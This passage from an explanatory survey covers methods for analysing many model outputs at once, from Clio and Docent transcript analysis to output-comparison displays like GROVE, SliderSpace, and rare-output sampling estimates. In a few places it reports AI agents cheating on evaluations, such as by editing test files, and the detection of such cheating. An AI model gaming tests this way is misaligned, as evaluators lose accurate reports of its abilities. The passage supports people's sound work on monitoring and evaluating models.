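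Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies. Anthropic ran the data collection, so the groups did not handle the raw conversations.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The last figure is hard to measure. If the 250,000 were a simple random sample, that would be at most 25 conversations, and a model that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others would produce about ten false cases for every real one.

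### Transcripts of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The record of its steps is called a transcript. A single transcript can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, so even a random sample of ten is a lot to read.

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this from Transluce, a research lab. Docent summarizes each transcript and marks notable moments, such as mistakes, near misses and cheating. A user can also describe a pattern in words, such as cases where the agent needed the internet but couldn't connect. A language model then searches every transcript for it, and Docent groups the matches. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, one step checks whether the agent in each transcript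 tried to open files that don't exist, and the next groups these failures by cause.

According to Transluce's profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Docent helped explain why the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Transluce used Docent to trace the drop to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. Running out of time is a different problem from being worse at the tasks. The finding is easy to confirm because time-outs can be counted without a language model.

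The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it has used similar tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations. Docent now includes an agent that investigates a whole collection of transcripts and writes a report. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the report cites every run behind each claim, so a reader can go from the summary back to the transcripts.

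Other researchers have adapted Clio's approach to agents, but descriptions of an agent's actions tend to group by project. For example, two agents searching for a function in different programs are doing the same thing, even though their descriptions share few words. *Hodoscope* (2026) solves this by having a model summarize the purpose of each action without project details. The summaries affect only the grouping, and the original records remain available on the map. Grouping the summaries made problems quicker to discover than grouping the raw text.

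*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes each run in six ways, including its result, the main error, how the agent planned and whether it checked its work. It groups these descriptions with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that normally leaves unusual items ungrouped. The paper then adds each leftover item to the most similar group. This includes every run in the overview but hides the oddest runs among ordinary ones.

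*TraceDance* (2026) analyzed 10,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 10,000 with another agent, OpenClaw. A model wrote a short phrase for the subject of each session and another for the type of task, and k-means sorted each set of phrases into 20 groups. When a session was so long that the agent had to compress its history, the model read only the part before the compression. The groups are therefore a better description of what people asked for than of what happened late in long sessions.

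### What small samples miss

Checking can't recover a difference that the proposer never suggested. Suppose 1% of the images in one set have a watermark and none in the other do. VisDiff samples 20 images from each set in each of three rounds. The chance that at least one sampled image has a watermark is about 45%. But GPT-4 is unlikely to suggest watermarks as a difference after seeing only one, and the chance that any round includes two or more is only about 5%.

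Zhong and colleagues partly avoided this problem in 2022 by choosing texts typical of each collection. They trained a classifier to tell the two collections apart and took some of the samples from the texts it classified with the most confidence. This helps when the collections overlap heavily, though a rare property will appear in those texts only if the classifier has learned to detect it.

VibeCheck's repeated rounds are another remedy, because later rounds look only at pairs that the earlier traits couldn't explain, which makes less common differences more likely to be noticed. Its traits identified the right chatbot in 69% of the Chatbot Arena pairs after one round and in 80% after three.

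Clio processes all of its input but then drops groups below a minimum size, which removes rare cases. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

### False summaries and generous judges

A language model's summary can read equally well whether or not it is true. Tamkin and colleagues compared 200 conversations with Clio's summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. The figure was 93% for ordinary conversations and 98% for those that safety tools had flagged. Most of the errors were omissions from long conversations on several topics. In a separate check, about 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there. Errors of this size hardly affect a group that makes up 10% of all conversations, but could easily outnumber the real cases in a group that makes up 0.1%.

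One way to prevent invented claims is to require evidence. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies communities of simulated agents, requires its annotating model to support every claim about an agent with an exact quotation from the record or drop the claim. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) used a similar rule when a model extracted 3,455 descriptions of behaviour from 211 papers. A simple program can check whether a quotation occurs in the source, but not whether it supports the claim. The rule also doesn't prevent omissions, which were Clio's most common error.

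Judges make mistakes too. In their 2023 study, Zhong and colleagues had a language model check the descriptions, then had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk recheck some of them on new texts. The table shows V for five of the descriptions.

| Description | Texts in which it was more common | V, people | V, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions lack of legroom | reviews of a budget airline, compared with its parent company | 0.16 | 0.38 |
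| has an informal tone | inputs that one of two language models got wrong | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| mentions children or family | happy moments described by women, compared with men | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| argues for fair treatment of immigrants | Obama's speeches, compared with Trump's | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | Trump's speeches, compared with Obama's | 0.09 | 0.19 |

All five differences were real, but the model's scores made them look about twice as large on average. Errors by the model may not explain the whole gap, because careless or uncertain human answers would make V smaller, and the model scored the same half of the data that the descriptions came from. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.71, so the model was better at ranking the differences than at estimating their size.

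A judge may also miss the same things as the model that wrote the description. VibeCheck's two judges come from different developers, but their agreement is weak evidence if both learned from similar texts. Dunlap and colleagues admit that their cheap judges were often wrong and that running VibeCheck again can produce different traits.

Vague questions make this worse, since two judges may understand "cheating" differently. Transluce tries to solve this by helping users turn such words into detailed instructions. For example, the instructions might cover whether an agent may look up the answer online, or whether editing a test file always counts as cheating. People can then label some runs themselves to check whether the judge follows the instructions.

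Human checks remain the most convincing, but they are expensive. Zhong and colleagues' system produced 3,296 descriptions from 675 real comparisons. The researchers picked 21 promising descriptions and paid people about $1,500 in total to check each one on fewer than 200 texts. Thirteen remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. At the same price per description, checking all 3,296 would have cost about $235,000.

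### Paying again for each question

Unlike an SAE, a language-model judge has to read the data again for every new description. Checking 60 descriptions on 17,000 texts takes just over a million judgements. VibeCheck's two judges compare each pair in both orders, so testing ten traits on 1,000 pairs takes 40,000 judgements. The researchers chose cheap models for this reason.

VisDiff avoids most of this computation because CLIP computes one embedding per image and one per description, and comparing them takes almost no time. Using CLIP was also more accurate than asking a model yes-or-no questions about each image. On the hard pairs, the first answer scored 0.61 with CLIP and 0.38 with the questions. The researchers think CLIP did better because its graded scores preserve small differences that a yes or no would hide.

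Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, including $45 for the first step. A new question requires repeating that step, which costs about $450 for a million conversations of average length. A large company can afford that, and an analyst who plans ahead can ask several questions at once. But agent transcripts are much longer. If a thousand transcripts have 200,000 tokens each, the model may have to reread all 200 million tokens for another question.

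In a lighter approach, a language model lists the things each text mentions, such as instruments and genres in descriptions of music, or diseases and symptoms in medical notes. A program then counts the items and draws a bar chart of the counts for each category.

The charts are easy to check because a bar for "violin" should lead to texts that mention violins. They are less useful for tone, reasoning or intent, which texts rarely name. A bar chart of diseases could also count a note that rules out pneumonia together with one that diagnoses it.

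## Viewing many outputs of a generative model at once

A chatbot chooses each word partly at random, so the same question usually gets a different reply each time. One reply is only one of many the model could have produced. Clio and Docent summarize existing conversations and transcripts, and data diffing compares the outputs of different models. Other tools run one prompt many times and display the results together, so a person can see which replies are common and how much they vary.

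### Repeating a single prompt

Brath, Bradley and Jonker (2023), in *Visualizing textual distributions of repeated LLM responses to characterize LLM knowledge*, gave ChatGPT a line from *Alice in Wonderland* and asked it 60 times to continue the passage. They lined up the replies under the original text and coloured the words that matched. For a much-quoted passage, only one reply had no matching words. For a rarely quoted passage, 29 of the 60 had none, but the best reply reproduced 138 words correctly. ChatGPT could therefore recite a long stretch of the rarely quoted passage, but anyone who asked only once could easily have missed this.

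In *Sensemaking Interfaces for Human Evaluation of Language Model Outputs*, Gero, Kummerfeld and Glassman (2022) generated 1,000 three-sentence stories about a toddler and a toy rabbit. They displayed the stories as a concordance, a table that lines up every occurrence of a word such as "rabbit" in one column and prints repeated text in grey. Without knowing in advance what kind of problem to look for, they found violent stories within minutes, including a set in which the rabbit's head comes off.

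### Five displays for dozens of replies

A concordance shows fragments, but many people want to compare whole replies. For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), Gero, Swoopes and colleagues first interviewed eight people who build or study systems based on language models. All eight read outputs by hand, because they could not tell from automatic scores which model or prompt would work for their task. One start-up founder printed and read a thousand replies.

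The researchers then built five displays for tens to hundreds of replies. None of them leaves out any text.

- The plain grid places replies side by side, for example with a column for each model and a row for each prompt.
- *Exact matches* marks the longest phrases that several replies share, each in its own colour.
- *Unique words* marks the five words in each reply with the highest TF-IDF scores, the measure that WizMap adapts for its labels.
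- The aligned grid gives the same colour to sentences that play the same role in different replies.
- The interleaved view takes the replies apart and lists those matching sentences under each other.

### How the alignment works

The last two displays use an algorithm called Positional Diction Clustering. It splits the replies into sentences, puts each sentence in a group of its own, and compares every pair of sentences X and Y by their words:

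content similarity = (words of X that appear in Y + words of Y that appear in X) / (words in X + words in Y)

Starting with the most similar pair, it merges the groups of two sentences if

1.5 × content similarity + position similarity > 1.2

and if at least 70% of the sentences in the merged group would come from different replies. Three sentences from only two replies would fail this condition, at 67%.

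Take three invented replies to a question about preparing for an exam:

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | Make a study plan. | Take short breaks. | Sleep well. |
| Reply 2 | Start with a study plan. | Take regular breaks. | Sleep well every night. |
| Reply 3 | First of all, sleep well. | Take breaks often. | Make flashcards. |

Let the three positions be 0, 0.5 and 1, and let position similarity be 1 minus the difference between two positions. The two sentences about a study plan share three words, so their content similarity is (3 + 3) / (4 + 5) = 0.67. Both come first, so their position similarity is 1. Their total similarity is 1.5 × 0.67 + 1 = 2, and they form a group. In the same way, the three sentences about breaks form a second group, and the two closing sentences about sleep form a third.

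"First of all, sleep well" also shares two words with "Sleep well", for a content similarity of 4/7, or 0.57. But the first sentence opens its reply and the second closes its own, so their position similarity is 0 and the total is only 0.86. "First of all, sleep well" stays ungrouped, and so does "Make flashcards". Ungrouped sentences are easy to spot in the interleaved view, which helps a reader find unusual content. That view also greys out any word that matches the word in the same place on the line above. Under "Take short breaks", the only word of "Take regular breaks" left in black is "regular".

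Sentences in the same position need a content similarity of only about 0.13 to match. Two ten-word sentences that each open a reply can match if they share just two words. This may be one reason some groups grew so large that users couldn't tell why two sentences belonged together.

### What people did with the displays

In a study with 24 graduate students, Gero and colleagues compared the displays with a plain list that users could group by model or prompt. In one task, the students chose one of nine rewrites of an email and edited it. The displays made no significant difference to the students' satisfaction with the result or the time they took, probably because nine short emails are easy to read in full.

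In the other task, students saw 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4 and listed the differences between the two models. With the new displays, they listed significantly more differences, and most found the task easier. They also worked longer, 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8, and those who spent more time tended to list more, so part of the gain may have come from the displays holding students' attention. The researchers counted the differences but did not report how many were correct. The aligned grid was the most popular display. With the plain list, several students forgot what they had concluded about one model by the time they had scrolled to the other.

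In eight case studies, people brought tasks from their own work:

- A journalist found that her prompt failed in 1 of 50 replies. This mattered because she wanted to build it into a web application, where a single malformed reply would break later steps.
- A writer asked a model to answer in the voice of a given character, such as the philosopher Hegel. If the replies shared many colours, he concluded that the model had a definite idea of that character.
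- Someone studying accounts of history found that the model Falcon 7B repeated whole sentences about the industrial revolution from one reply to the next, while GPT-4 repeated far less.
- A participant working on trademark law wanted to see each sentence in context and could not imagine reading more than 20 replies at a time.

The alignment marked nothing in poems and story continuations because the replies had so little in common. Long replies produced too many groups to give each a distinguishable colour.

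### GROVE

The displays by Gero and colleagues print a phrase 40 times if it appears in 40 replies. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, which prints a shared phrase once and draws each reply as a line through it.

Before designing it, the researchers interviewed 13 people who study language models or use them in research. The interviewees often looked at five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt, usually in a programming notebook or a text file, and found longer lists overwhelming. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand. Five used models to generate data, such as film reviews, and needed it to be varied.

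The participants wanted to know what a typical output looked like, how much the others differed from it and whether there were rare exceptions, but they had no agreed way to measure any of this for text. One participant had generated stories with different plots but always the same heroes, a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether the stories counted as similar.

GROVE builds its graph in four steps:

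1. Split each reply into words and link each word to the next, which gives one chain per reply. The user can also choose phrases or whole sentences.
2. Score pairs of words from different replies by how similar their embeddings are, minus 1/20 for every place by which their positions differ. For common words such as "the", use the neighbouring words' embeddings instead.
3. Merge two words if their score is above 0.5, unless this would create a loop.
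4. Collapse stretches without branches, and draw each reply as one continuous line.

If the same word appears five places later in another reply, the two occurrences score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and merge, but at twelve places apart they score 0.4 and stay separate.

Following a single continuous line through GROVE's graph shows which combinations of words occurred in a reply. Suppose one reply is "Elara was a botanist from Kent" and another is "Thorne was a pilot from Leeds". If GROVE merges "was a" and "from", a reader who doesn't follow a single line could trace "Elara was a pilot from Kent" through the graph, although no reply contained it.

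More common words appear larger, so repetition stands out. Most characters in biographies of an invented historical figure were called Elara. A model asked to name a Greek god or goddess kept answering Zeus and varied only the phrasing.

### Where reading the raw outputs worked better

Reif and colleagues ran three online experiments in which people used both the graph and a plain list. Participants played game designers testing prompts for monsters and places. In the first experiment, they judged which of two sets of outputs was more diverse. In the second, they answered questions about 20 outputs from one prompt, such as which name appeared most often. In the third, they compared 20 outputs from each of two prompts, for instance by guessing which prompt had produced a given sentence.

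| Task | People in the analysis | More accurate display | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging diversity | 36 | graph | 12 points |
| Understanding one set | 26 | list | 6 points |
| Finding differences between two sets | 40 | list | 10 points |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the second analysis left out 18 of 44 participants because they had not finished with both displays. In the diversity task, the correct answer was the set generated at the higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. The two temperatures differed by only 0.1, so some sets marked as more diverse may not have been.

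The graph is better for an overall impression, and the list is better for names, phrases and counts. About 80% of participants liked the idea of combining the two, which GROVE does, but the experiments didn't test the combination. The graph works best for short replies with a similar structure, such as translations of the same line. For a prompt like "tell me a story about Seattle", the lines split early and rarely meet again, and adding more replies makes them more tangled.

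### Scoring what is typical of a place or period

A grid of generated pictures is quicker to skim than a page of text, but it doesn't show which details the model associates with a label such as "France" or "1920s". Siglidis, Holynski and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools*, found a way to measure this. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, it receives a photograph mixed with random noise, along with a caption, and has to predict the noise. If the caption makes the prediction better, the picture probably contains something the model associates with it:

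typicality of picture x for label c = average of (error without the label − error with the label)

The average covers many random noise patterns at different strengths. The model makes an error at every point of the picture, so each part gets its own score. If the error on a patch showing a roof window is 0.30 with the caption "A Google streetview image" and 0.24 with "A Google streetview image of France", the patch scores 0.06, the difference between the two. A patch of plain sky with an error of 0.20 under both captions scores 0.

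Siglidis and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the collection they wanted to study. They then took the five most typical patches from each image, kept the 1,000 highest-scoring patches for each label, and sorted those into 32 groups with k-means. A reader can look over the groups in a few minutes. They included running boards for cars of the 1920s, military caps for portraits of the 1940s, and Japanese electricity warning signs, Thai bollards and American post boxes for street views.

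Some groups showed traces left by scanning old photographs or processing street views. These traces help identify the period or place, much as the source tag helped identify horses, but they have nothing to do with life there. Some k-means groups were also mixed or repeated other groups.

The researchers also had the model redraw street scenes from each of ten countries as if they were in the other nine, which produced about 100,000 pictures. Roofs tended to turn dark brown for the United Kingdom and black for Japan. Scenes moved to Thailand or Brazil gained potted plants, and those moved to Nigeria gained dirt roads and people. These changes show the model's associations, which may be stereotypes. Before the extra training, Stable Diffusion turned a French road into a river when asked to move the scene to Thailand.

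### SliderSpace

Typicality scores require labels. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and look for the main ways in which its pictures differ:

1. Generate about 5,000 pictures from the prompt, each from different random noise.
2. Compute a CLIP embedding for each picture.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.
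4. For each direction, train a small add-on to the image generator that shifts pictures that way.

The training in the last step minimizes

loss = 1 − cos(change in the picture's embedding, chosen direction)

which is 0 when the add-on moves the embedding exactly along the chosen direction. Each add-on works as a slider. Moving it shows what the direction means, and a language model can suggest a name for it from examples. Finding 64 directions took under two hours on one A100 processor.

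To test how much the sliders cover, the researchers used a catalogue that enthusiasts had compiled by hand of 4,388 artists whose styles the generator SDXL can imitate. They extracted 64 directions from the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and made pictures with three random sliders at a time. People judged these more diverse than pictures prompted with real artists' names in 54% of comparisons, which is close to even. But each comparison included only nine pictures per method, too few to show whether the sliders cover all the styles in the catalogue. The directions also don't necessarily correspond to particular artists.

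SliderSpace is better at showing what a generator can produce than what it usually produces. Pictures made with random sliders were more varied than those from the prompt alone, so the share with a given property may not match ordinary use. Principal components also favour common differences. If a property appears in a share p of the pictures and shifts the embedding by a distance d, it adds p(1 − p)d² to the variation. A property in half the pictures adds 0.25d², while one in 1% adds only about 0.01d² and is unlikely to get a slider. The result also depends on the embedding model. Replacing CLIP with a face-recognition model revealed finer differences between faces.

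### How the prompt and temperature change the view

Each of these displays shows a model's outputs for one prompt under one group of settings. In 2022, Gero and colleagues added single words to the request for a story about a toddler and a rabbit. With "crazy", the toy often came to life. "Funny" had much the same effect but produced hardly any humour, and "exciting" and "boring" made no noticeable difference. A reader couldn't have predicted these effects from the original 1,000 stories.

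Temperature changes how often each output appears. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score z, and at temperature T

probability of word i = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all words)

Suppose two candidate words have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, so the second word appears in about one of every 82 replies. At 2, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and it appears in a quarter of them. Brath and colleagues found that the text repeated itself at a temperature of 0.2 and rarely matched the book at 1.2, so they used the default of 0.7. Someone who wants to know what users will see should sample at the temperature the product uses.

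### How many samples a rare output needs

The chance of missing a rare output follows the same formula as for random samples of a dataset, (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing an output with a probability of 1%, the number of replies n must satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 replies, or about 300. The table gives the chance of seeing an output at least once.

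| Replies | Output with probability 10% | Output with probability 1% | Output with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The experiments with GROVE used sets of 20 outputs. Gero and colleagues used sets of at most 50 in their user study and in most of their case studies. Sets of this size show the common outputs well but will usually miss one that occurs 1% of the time.

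Small samples also give only a rough idea of how common a failure is. The journalist's one failure in 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 11%. If she had seen none, the rate could still have been nearly 6%.

Repeated sampling is impractical for very rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n outputs almost always contains no cases, so it can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰ from 1 in 10²⁰. A deliberate search may find an example sooner, as AdaVision's users did with image classifiers. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding one failure doesn't show how likely it is.

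Rare outputs matter because popular models answer so many requests. A behaviour that occurs once in a million replies would occur about a thousand times in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such cases from a smaller test. For each query, they estimate the probability that it leads to a given behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The accuracy of these forecasts depends on how closely the test queries match what users later ask.
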